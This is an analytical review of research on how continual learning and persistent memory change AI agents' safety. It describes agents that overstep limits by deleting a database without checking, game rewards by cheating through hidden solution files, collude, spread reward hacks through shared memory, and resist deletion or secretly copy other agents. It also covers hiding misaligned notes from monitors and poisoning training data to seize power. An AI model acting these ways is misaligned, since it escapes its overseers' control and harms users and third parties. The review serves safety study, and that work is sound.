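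Early stopping also assumes that the task will end. An agent that practises the same job for months may continue well past the point at which Schreiber and Goldstein would have stopped, and they could find that point only by testing many checkpoints against a copy trained on secure code. Other remedies may make the problem harder to detect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found that three mitigations in production use all reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared in response to particular triggers, some of them harmless prompts. Evaluators would miss the remaining misalignment if their tests did not include a trigger.

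### Filtering what the model learns from

Developers could screen deployment data and let the agent learn only from acceptable material. This should catch obvious problems, but research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes chose the cat when asked for its favourite animal. An agent that trained on other agents' transcripts could pick up their traits in a similar way.

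Subliminal learning may be less general than it first appeared. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with LoRA and found that it depended on the adapter's rank, the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change each weight matrix. The effect weakened if the rank was too low or too high, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

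The effect also depended on the prompt. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the standing instructions from its training. Without those instructions the rate was 12.9 per cent, against 8.9 per cent before training. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation holds there. If it does, personalised learning is the main concern, because small adapters are a cheap way to give each customer separate updates.

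### How well fine-tuning represents continual learning

The most obvious difference is the number of updates. The studies above cover three to five rounds of training, each on roughly 5,000 examples. Cursor's fastest schedule, one update every five hours, would produce about 1,750 updates in a year. The experiments do not show what happens over that many updates. In Guo and colleagues' study, the unprotected model's refusals declined more slowly after the third subject, but only because they were approaching a floor. The researchers also warn that their protective method could eventually run out of directions in which it lets the model learn.

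The experiments also use different data from what a deployed assistant would learn from. Experiments with harmless data understate the risk from malicious users. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 100 adversarial examples can undo extensive safety training. Experiments on emergent misalignment probably overstate the risk from ordinary use, because every example in the training set is bad, whereas a deployed assistant would see a mixture of good and bad examples. The mixture would also include harmful requests that the assistant correctly refused. If the assistant learned from these refusals, ordinary use would supply some of the safety examples that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had to add.

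Most of the experiments used LoRA, which can change a model less than training all its weights can. Methods designed for continual learning may change it even less. Sparse memory fine-tuning, for example, might preserve refusals as well as it preserved general knowledge, but Lin and colleagues did not measure refusals. Chen and colleagues found preference training and reinforcement learning the least damaging of the methods they tested, so experiments based on supervised fine-tuning may show more erosion than would occur in agents that learn from rewards. Those agents also risk learning to exploit the reward.

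A continual learner could also have a safeguard that most of these experiments lack, the ability to withhold or undo an update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes training on an output only after a monitor has approved it, and predicts little loss of capability. This could stop an agent from learning from obvious sabotage. It would do much less to stop harmless data from weakening alignment training, because a monitor would have no reason to reject a correct summary of a German article.

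To catch gradual erosion, a developer would have to track the total change across updates. Oxford AIGI suggests drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation when a model had moved too far from the version evaluators tested. Finding a measure of distance that tracks safety is difficult. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far training had rotated an internal direction associated with refusal. In Mistral, the direction rotated about as much when the model became less safe as when training on examples of safe answers made it refuse almost every harmful request.

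### Knowledge left out of pre-training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that the model lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as showing that filtering is currently the strongest defence against adversarial fine-tuning. An attacker who trains away a filtered model's refusals must still supply the missing knowledge.

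Once a model can fill such gaps in deployment, its developer has to screen what it reads, which is harder than screening a fine-tuning job. A company that offers fine-tuning receives the customer's whole dataset and can scan it at once, but a malicious user of a continual learner could supply the same material one item at a time, without any single session looking alarming. The essay compares this to the situation with open-weight models, which users can already fine-tune on anything.

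The same problem affects information that might help a model evade oversight. Developers can remove discussions of deceptive strategies from the pre-training data, but an agent may come across them later. It may also learn about its developer's current monitoring systems from documents that did not exist when the pre-training data was filtered.

Filtering still has some value, because anyone who wants the missing material has to find it and get the agent to learn it, which takes more effort than asking a model that already knows it. A developer could also switch off learning in sessions that touch on dangerous subjects, so the agent could read a document without retaining it. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can check that text, which is much less work than checking everything the agent has seen.

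Filtering may also influence a model's dispositions early in training, but the evidence on how long this lasts is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) that compared models pre-trained on four different selections of data. All four showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been least misaligned beforehand. Chen and colleagues, however, mention exploratory work in which some properties acquired in pre-training resisted later change. That work aimed to make safety features hard to remove, which is a narrower goal than preventing a model from learning a subject it encounters every day.

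## Agents with memory compared with single-session studies

An agent's notes can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same. Most alignment experiments exclude this effect by design. In a single-session behavioural study, researchers start a model with an empty memory, give it a task, record what it does and discard the session. They repeat this many times and report how often some behaviour occurred.

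Every run in a single-session study starts from the same state, so researchers can change one thing, such as a sentence in the instructions, and attribute any consistent difference in behaviour to that change. They can compare models on identical tasks, and other laboratories can check the results. A single run can also prove that a model is capable of some kind of misconduct. But the results only describe how an agent behaves before it has built up any memory from earlier sessions.

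Turning memory on during a standard test is not enough to study its effects. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) notes that many benchmarks supply each question with its own evidence, so nothing a system learns from one question is meant to help with the next. It argues that any difference memory seems to make on such a benchmark is more likely due to a flaw in the experiment than a real effect. To study memory, researchers have to fill it with relevant experience first or use tasks that share a history.

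An agent with memory acts, writes a note, retrieves the note in a later session, acts on it and writes again. In the notation used earlier, its behaviour in session k follows f(θ₀, mₖ, cₖ). The memory then becomes

mₖ₊₁ = U(mₖ, cₖ, aₖ)

where aₖ is what the agent did and U is the rule for updating the memory. One unusual action can therefore affect every later session.

### Four sessions with one agent

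Suppose a company tests a coding agent by asking it to delete an old database. The access log shows that another team's software read from the database that morning. The agent passes if it notices this and asks the user before deleting anything. With an empty memory, it passes. The company deploys the agent, and one user has four sessions with it:

1. The user asks the agent to delete an outdated to-do list. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to stop asking. It deletes the file and writes: "User doesn't want to confirm deletion of outdated files."
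2. The user wants some old build folders gone. The agent reads its note and deletes them without asking, and the user raises no objection. It writes: "User prefers clean-up jobs done without confirmation."
3. The user asks the agent to revoke a development token that nobody uses. The agent does so at once and writes: "For anything old or unused, go ahead and report afterwards."
4. The user asks the agent to delete an old database. The agent retrieves its notes, deletes the database and reports back. The other team's software stops working.

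Each note is a reasonable summary of what the user seemed to want. But the scope grew from outdated files to clean-up jobs to anything old or unused, and the agent stopped checking whether other people needed something, though nobody had told it to stop. This happened without any change to the weights that had passed the test.

The example is invented, but its first session follows an experiment in *The Memory Trap* (2026). The researchers had agents carry out 20 low-risk coding operations for a user who objected to requests for confirmation, and let the agents write notes on the experience. They then gave agents such notes in 200 simulated high-stakes scenarios, where checking the environment would reveal a reason to ask before acting. They also ran agents with the raw transcript instead of notes, and agents with no memory, which separates the effect of the experience from that of the agent's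 summary. The paper concludes that agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions.

### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

Harmless experience can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models. The agents first did ordinary web tasks and stored what they learned. They then received harmful requests, with the three most relevant memories in the context. On BrowserART, a test of harmful browser tasks, the share of requests the agents carried out rose from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 65 to 77 per cent for Qwen3-8B. All seven models also became less safe on a test with household tasks and on a second web test, though the change on the web test was only about 2 to 7 percentage points.

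Longer prompts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38 per cent of the BrowserART requests, close to its original 37 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the matching run with memories. The content of the memories therefore seems to matter. Zhao and colleagues think this is because records of successful work describe how to complete a task but rarely when to decline one. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe.

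Some of the increase reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which memory turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. On the household test, 39 per cent of Claude's cases occurred mainly because the memories helped it format its output correctly. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task in those cases, and the test counted that failure as safe. On BrowserART, help with formatting explained only 9 per cent of Claude's cases.

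Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Their coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a benchmark of ordinary software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. Before it had these strategies, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code and complied successfully with 0.6 per cent. With them in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent and complied successfully with 20.6 per cent. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases, so the fall in refusals overstates the harm it did. Instructing the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

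A deployed agent would also receive some harmful requests, and could store its refusals. When Zhao and colleagues added such refusals to the agent's memory, its safety declined much less, but it succeeded at fewer harmless tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw a similar trade-off when they trained models on safe answers.

### True memories in the wrong place

An accurate stored fact can still do harm if the agent uses it for the wrong person or purpose. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical office assistant that answers one diabetic patient with details from another's records.

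It is hard to measure how this risk grows over time, because an agent's work also changes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran email agents with and without memory on an Enron mailbox covering January 2000 to August 2001. Violations accumulated for both, as the company approached collapse and the emails became more sensitive. The researchers therefore built up a memory 200 interactions at a time and, at each stage, tested the agent on the same 40 questions with a read-only copy of that memory. They called a violation memory-induced if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

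In two simulated offices, the rate of such violations reached roughly 30 to 50 per cent with memory systems that searched widely through past exchanges. With a system that favoured recent exchanges, the rate often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent and rose little over time. The researchers built their stress test from questions that had caused problems in a pilot run, but randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure excludes answers that memory made safer, so it doesn't show the net effect. A separate comparison, however, found more violations overall in agents with memory.

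The choice of memory system makes a large difference to safety, but studies disagree about which kind is safest. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations with systems that retrieved summaries. In one case, a system merged two authorised emails, about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. The agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Harmless memories about a user made agents comply with more harmful requests in most categories. The effect was smallest with Mem0, which stores fairly abstract memories, and largest with systems that keep detailed records of events. The two studies measure different failures. A summary can combine facts that should be kept separate, while a detailed record may make a harmful request look more legitimate. A developer would have to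 test the memory system it plans to use.

Unrelated memories can also make an agent less careful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, 20 software tasks in which following a stored workflow note could expose a password. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine conversations between developers to the agents' memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, and no agent flagged the danger. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10 per cent (two tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30 per cent (six tasks) on SecLaw. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was the length of the memory or its frequent mentions of configurations and services.

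### Rewarded shortcuts

The agents in the examples so far applied a reasonable lesson too widely, but feedback can also teach an agent a bad lesson directly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which some action had earned good ratings, each followed by a new request for which that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose reassurance had earned good ratings told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the highly rated action in more than 60 per cent of cases. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary feedback would mislead an agent.

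They also let a customer service agent build up its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it began to give refunds too readily. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. That one incident was apparently enough to change its behaviour, whereas in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' offices the risk grew with the amount of stored material. The timing is approximate because the researchers tested the agent only every ten rounds, with ten questions each time.

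*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is named after the shift it studies, from behaviour that training instilled to behaviour that experience rewards. In the first experiment, agents solved mathematics problems with or without a coding tool. They lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and earned 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On hard problems, using the tool therefore gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

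The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning to use the tool, then gave it a growing history of easy problems. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. The untrained model's accuracy ended slightly higher, at 50.3 per cent. The experiment shows that a few rewarded experiences can override a trained habit, though neglecting a useful tool is poor judgement rather than misconduct.

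In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided over three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if not, while abstainers kept what they had. When success required four colluders, reinforcement learning cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent, but the rate rose again once agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight, early failures reinforced the trained behaviour and reduced collusion, often to almost nothing.

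Han and colleagues conclude that current alignment training offers limited protection, but their third experiment is more encouraging. Agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Agents given preference training for these roles violated them at a consistently low rate, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini without that training abandoned their roles more often as the rounds went on.

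Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid the solution to a word game in a file the models could find. Each run consisted of ten games, with the earlier games still in the context, so the study is also relevant to drift within one long context. Two of the five models never cheated here. The other three often needed several games to find the file, and after cheating once they almost always cheated again. A single-game test would have missed much of this behaviour. But the repetition doesn't prove that cheating once made the models more willing to cheat, because by then they also knew where to find the solution.

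Shortcuts can also pass between agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), an agent trained to exploit flaws in its scoring recorded its submissions and their results in a shared memory. Other agents that consulted the memory picked up the strategy, with Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 doing so more than Claude Opus 5. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that improved performance is an unreliable test of which lessons to store, because many apparently useful lessons contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly.

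### Corrupted memories

Much of the security literature concerns a different threat, in which an attacker plants material in an agent's memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such material can persist, spread and resist clean-up. For example, if the agent has copied a planted instruction into a summary, deleting the original would not remove the copy.

The remedies differ too. Recording who wrote each memory helps against an attacker, but it would not have saved the database, because the agent wrote all the notes itself from genuine conversations. Those notes needed to include limits, such as the kinds of file the user had in mind. When the feedback rewarded a shortcut, the record may be accurate in every detail, so the developer has to correct the feedback.

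### Which findings held

The models' safety rankings carried over to agents with memory better than the measured rates did. In Zhao and colleagues' BrowserART test, experience raised compliance by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the seven models stayed in the same order, except for two that had been tied. The model that was safest in the original results was still the safest. On the household test, the safest and least safe models also kept their places, though the order in between changed.

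Very low rates of misconduct in single-session tests did not reliably stay low when agents had memory. In one set of cases, Shao and colleagues found no misconduct when models had no memory, but most leading models failed when they had it. A single-session result near zero therefore can't replace a test with a full memory, though building realistic memories for such tests is a separate problem.

None of these experiments measures how often memory causes harm in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that research on memory risks has not established how common they are in deployed systems. Many of the models tested are also no longer current, and stronger models may be less affected by memory. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests with software agents, Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase in violations.

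### Reading the notes

An overseer can read text notes and catch mistakes in them. Anyone who read the agent's third note about old and unused things could have narrowed it before the agent deleted the database. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks* (DeChant, 2025) warns that memory of particular past events could help agents deceive people and understand their own situation, but argues that it could also help people monitor agents and explain their actions. DeChant proposes that users should be able to read, add and delete memories and detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. The last proposal conflicts with systems in which agents revise their own notes. A developer could compromise by also keeping a log that the agent can't alter.

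A memory store becomes harder to inspect as it grows. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated offices each produced about 4,000 interactions, which would take a person 67 hours to read at one minute each. The reader could still miss harm that arises only when the agent combines several harmless items, as in the severance case, because there are more than 10 billion ways to choose three items from 4,000.

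An automatic monitor can check just the items that the agent retrieves for a given request. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97 per cent of violations in the medical office and 98 per cent in the registrar's office before the agent answered. Its other published scores imply that roughly half or somewhat more of its alarms were false. Deliberate concealment may be harder to catch. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to pursue harmful goals. Even with a model auditing the agents' notes, a later agent still carried out the goal in 34 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent without the audit.

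An overseer may also inspect memories that have little influence on the agent. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents rely on raw records of past work but often overlook or misinterpret summaries. Summaries are the easiest memories for a person to check, so an overseer might approve a sensible summary while the agent follows a detail in the raw record.

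Many memory systems use vectors only for search and keep the text alongside them, so people can still read it. If an agent kept its history only as vectors, as it could with a trained cache like those in *Cartridges*, an overseer would have nothing to read. The overseer could still compare the agent's behaviour with and without the memory, but this would show only that the memory had an effect, not what the agent had learned.

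## Whether remembered reflection can change an agent's goals

The agent that deleted the database had stored notes about its user and its work. An agent could also store conclusions about its own goals, such as which of two principles should take priority when they conflict. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an agent's alignment can effectively change as it learns, even if nobody sets out to retrain it. Herd considers weight updates as well as notes, but the argument also applies to an agent whose weights stay fixed.

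### Same goal, new beliefs

Herd starts from the claim that useful agents will have memory. He compares a model without it to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn to recognise common errors and exceptions. Memory also saves money, because an agent doesn't have to repeat the reasoning that led to a difficult solution. Writing in April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Coding agents now write notes for their later sessions, so his premise needs little further defence.

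The next premise is that new beliefs change what an agent does in pursuit of the same goal. Let V(x) be the value that an agent places on an outcome x, and let m be its stored beliefs. An agent that pursues V chooses the action

a* = argmaxₐ E[V(x) | a, m]

which is the action with the highest expected value given those beliefs. If m changes, a* can change while V stays the same. Language models don't literally carry out this calculation, but the argument only requires that their beliefs affect how they pursue their goals.

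Most new beliefs, such as which folder the reports go in, only make an agent more effective. Others change what a goal applies to. Herd imagines an agent, trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, that concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs. Suppose a company asks this agent to delete 500 old AI assistants to free up storage. With an empty memory, it treats the request as routine and deletes them. But if it has stored the note "AI systems with memories of their own are people", its rule against harming people counts against the deletion. It might refuse, or secretly copy the assistants elsewhere.

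On a strict reading, this agent's beliefs have changed but its goal hasn't. The distinction makes little difference to an evaluator, because either way the earlier test no longer predicts what the agent will do. It matters more to a developer, who might correct a mistaken belief with evidence or by deleting a note. Those fixes might not work on a changed goal. Preventing such beliefs would be hard, and Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate them from the learning that makes agents useful.

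Finally, stored conclusions persist, so a single session can affect all the later ones. Suppose an agent reaches some troubling conclusion about its goals in one session out of 10,000. The chance that it does so at least once in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

or about 63 per cent after 10,000 sessions. An evaluator who ran 1,000 sessions before release would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it.

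### Value systematization

Reflection might also replace an agent's values instead of extending them to new cases. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent starts treating its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who cares about keeping promises, helping friends and avoiding cruelty might decide that these all matter because they increase welfare. The new principle gives clear answers where the old values were vague, but it can require things the person would once have rejected.

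A similar process could turn an AI's mostly acceptable values into dangerous ones. In one of Ngo's examples, an AI has learned to value forming emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, and it systematizes these values into a goal of gaining influence over humans. The result need not be harmful, since an AI might instead combine obedience and human morality into the goal of doing what people would want in some idealized setting.

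Ngo gives reasons to expect less systematization in AIs than in people. Systematization involves a tradeoff between simplifying values and preserving existing ones. Artificial networks are less constrained in size and data than human brains, so they probably have less need to simplify. Even people systematize only some of their values. They often try to make their moral views consistent, but rarely their taste in food.

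Much of Ngo's account also concerns training, which tends to favour simple solutions when it adjusts the weights. An agent with fixed weights and only a notes file would not be under that pressure, so it would have to systematize its values by explicit reasoning. Repeated summarising might have a similar effect to training, because an agent that kept condensing its notes about what matters could end up with fewer and broader principles, much as the database agent's permission to delete files grew wider with each note.

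### What could prompt reflection on goals

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists four likely triggers:

- *Conflicting goals.* An agent may find that honesty and helpfulness require different answers, and decide to rank one above the other from then on.
- *Unfamiliar cases.* Where human preferences are unclear, an agent can't simply follow them. It has to work out what people would endorse.
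- *Changed concepts.* An agent that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. It could keep valuing the intuitive notion, find something else to value, or conclude that nothing matters.
- *Invitations from developers.* In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that the model will reach a "reflective equilibrium" in which it endorses its core values, and asks to hear about any disagreement.

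Inviting reflection during training lets evaluators test a model that has already reached its conclusions. But training can't cover every case or conceptual change that an agent will encounter after release.

### Why some values might spread

An agent's conclusions matter more if other copies can read them. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen argues that values favouring long-term influence are especially likely to spread through shared memory. An agent with such a value has a reason to make future copies share it, whereas an agent that prefers short sentences does not. Mallen adds that many influence-seeking values are dangerous.

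In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer handles AI welfare. Usually it responds in a trivial way, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally it tries to make future copies care more about AI welfare by writing a note in a memory bank that humans can't read. The concern might eventually become strong enough that the AI tries to take power over the company, for instance by secretly poisoning the training data for later models.

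Suppose each existing note promoting a value leads to an average of R new ones. After k rounds, N₀ notes become N₀Rᵏ. If R is 0.5, ten notes have practically vanished after ten rounds, but if R is 1.5, they have become about 577. Mallen's argument gives a reason to expect a higher R for influence-seeking values than for other values, but it doesn't show that R is above 1, which sustained growth requires.

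Mallen suggests that developers can also lower R by giving agents several independent memory banks, running some agents without memory, and periodically deleting what agents have stored. He calls the risk speculative and had seen no clear concrete example of it when he wrote.

### Personas that users passed on

In the closest observed case, people carried chatbot personas from one conversation to another. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found many users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot. The personas shared unusual interests, especially spirals and recursion. With their users' help, they spread "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Most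 cases began with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but users often moved their personas to other models.

Lopez tried a few of the seeds on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced the right sort of persona. This is reasonable evidence that text can carry a recognisable persona between sessions and models without changing the weights. But Lopez was looking for such accounts, so the collection can't show how common the phenomenon was. It also includes few full transcripts.

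The role of memory is also unclear. On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on past chats, and some users credited this feature with helping their personas emerge. But the surge began around the start of April, and Lopez thinks an update on March 27 was more likely the main cause.

Researchers and commentators disagree about what drove the spread. One critical commenter on the post argues that users' beliefs explain their behaviour, since people who think they have met a sentient being in trouble will try to help it. Lopez accepts that altruism played a part but thinks the chatbots also gave users an inflated sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that discussion of the personas has been fairly descriptive and considers what the comparison with parasites would predict.

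None of this is strong evidence that reflection changed a model's goals. A model given a description of a mystical persona may simply play the part. The users also did much of what a shared memory would do automatically, by choosing what to save and where to post it.

### Would reflection reach final goals?

Any agent that plans has to reflect on how to achieve its goals, but it is less obvious that it would also question its final goals, or change them if it did. In a small survey of AI safety researchers, eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents capable of transforming the economy.

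Herd argues in a follow-up, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), that the two kinds of reflection are hard to keep apart. An agent that finishes part of a task has to recall what that part was for, which leads it back to the user's request. It could stop there, or it could ask why it follows users' requests at all. The request differs from the agent's other subgoals only by its special status, and an agent trained to clarify its goals might try to clarify this one too.

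Reinforcement learning should discourage such digressions, since a model that changes its goal halfway through a task will usually fail. But Herd points out that this pressure fades once a model stops changing goals in training, because there are no more failures to penalise. The habit of sticking to its goal may therefore be only just strong enough for the training tasks, and a stronger reason to reflect could overcome it in deployment.

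An agent that asks why it follows instructions may still keep following them. Herd's possible answers include harmless ones, such as that the agent's goal is to follow instructions. He also thinks reflection could make an agent's goals more stable, if the agent settled on explicit priorities and then protected them. That stability would help if the priorities were good, but it would also make bad priorities harder to correct.

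### Character training and readable notes

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that reflection would never dramatically override values deeply instilled by character training. Kind children rarely become cruel adults, which gives this some support. Herd doubts that the comparison with people holds, because human brains have mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while a person reasons, and he thinks language models lack them.

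Herd may underestimate how much character training continues to shape an agent with fixed weights. The weights that produce its kind behaviour also produce its reflection and affect how it interprets every note it later reads, so character training could help the agent resist a bad conclusion each time it came up. An agent that trains on its own conclusions has less protection, because that training can change those weights.

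In Han and colleagues' experiments, only some trained behaviour persisted through later experience. Those agents were responding to incentives and other agents' behaviour, so the results provide little evidence about values that an agent has reflected on.

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that agents whose goals are stored in human-readable text make a catastrophic loss of control less likely. An overseer would probably notice the note saying that AI systems are people. But Herd's argument is about changes in beliefs, and a belief that changes an agent's priorities could look like an ordinary fact about its work. Mallen warns that agents may also find it easy to hide messages about misaligned goals in readable text. Das and colleagues found that auditing notes can help but doesn't solve the problem.

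Developers could ask a fresh copy of the original model to inspect the notes, since that model was not misaligned at release. But the copy might find the notes persuasive and not report them. Text is also easy to duplicate. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a scenario in which agents copy the files that define their personality and start new agents from them, without having to steal any weights.

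### Experiments that would settle more of this

Researchers have shown that notes can change an agent's later behaviour, and Lopez has documented personas that moved between chats as text. There are also anecdotes about reflection itself, such as the "Nova" cases Herd mentions, in which a chatbot claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Herd hadn't tried to reproduce them. It is still a prediction that an agent's own reflection, once stored, would lastingly change its goals. When Herd searched in September 2025, he found no experiment that directly tested the effects of reasoning about goals. The closest he found was 2024 work by Lucassen and colleagues on whether models moved sensibly from subgoals back to the goals above them.

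Herd suggests using existing memory systems in text-based virtual environments, where agents wouldn't need to be good at real work. To isolate the effect of remembered reflection, researchers could have every agent reason about the same conflict between two goals, then let half of them keep their conclusions and replace the other half's with unrelated notes of the same length. If the agents that kept their conclusions made different choices in later sessions, the stored reflection would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to record actions as well as statements, because a model can state a new principle without changing its behavior.

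Other proposals test particular triggers. To study conflicting goals, researchers could train a model to pursue different goals in different contexts, then put it in a situation that activates all of them. To study changed concepts, they could train a model on an invented discovery, such as a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands, and see whether it values these animals' lives as it does other animals' lives.

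Another design tests whether a model's values stabilize. A model receives a list of principles and revises it, a fresh copy revises the result, and so on until a copy makes no changes. Researchers could compare results for consistent and contradictory lists, and for models with extensive character training and models with none. If different starting lists converged on similar principles, developers would have some basis for predicting which principles a model would reach through reflection.

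Testing Mallen's argument requires an experiment with many agents and a shared memory. Researchers could give a few agents an influence-seeking value and a few others a neutral preference, then count how many later notes promote each. The counts would give an estimate of R for each and show whether it exceeds 1 under ordinary oversight. Mallen cautions that results from today's agents may not transfer, because future systems may implement long-term memory in a substantially different way.

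## Long-context drift as a preview of learning after deployment

Researchers can only study the effects of months of reflection or thousands of weight updates in a system that undergoes them. It is much easier to give a static model one very long conversation and see how its behaviour changes. If context changes a model in much the same way as training does, these experiments could show in advance how a model would change as it learns in deployment.

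### Four kinds of drift

Drift within one context is a change in a model's behaviour, stated beliefs or goals as its context window fills, while its weights stay the same. Suppose a company sets up an investment assistant to keep carbon emissions low and always reply in French. If it starts replying in English many hours into a session, it has forgotten an instruction. If it buys oil shares, that is goal drift. If it supports a carbon tax in the morning and opposes it in the evening, its stated belief has changed. If it begins to talk like a mystic who has known the user for centuries, that is persona drift, a move away from the helpful character that post-training gave it.

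Researchers measure all four by comparing the model late in a session with itself at the start, or with a copy that had a different session. In an early example, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instructions. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a probe question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how likely the text is to be French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow the other chatbot's. A related model also paid less attention to its instructions with each new turn, which may cause the drift or merely coincide with it.

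Few personas can be scored by a short program. *SPASM* (2026) instead asks a simulated person about their motivations at several points in a conversation, turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measures its distance from the answer given before the conversation. The distance shows how much an answer has changed, but not whether it has become worse.

### Goal drift in trading agents

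For goals, researchers can measure actions instead of answers. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed for the opposite goal. The researchers calculated

GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_e is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, and φ_b is the share in a run without pressure. An agent that invests 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it scores 0.2. Negative scores count as zero.

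Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Telling them to pursue only that goal almost eliminated the drift, but this helped less when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some longer than 90,000 tokens. The models failed to sell old holdings that conflicted with their goal more often than they bought new ones.

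Arike and colleagues also investigated what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

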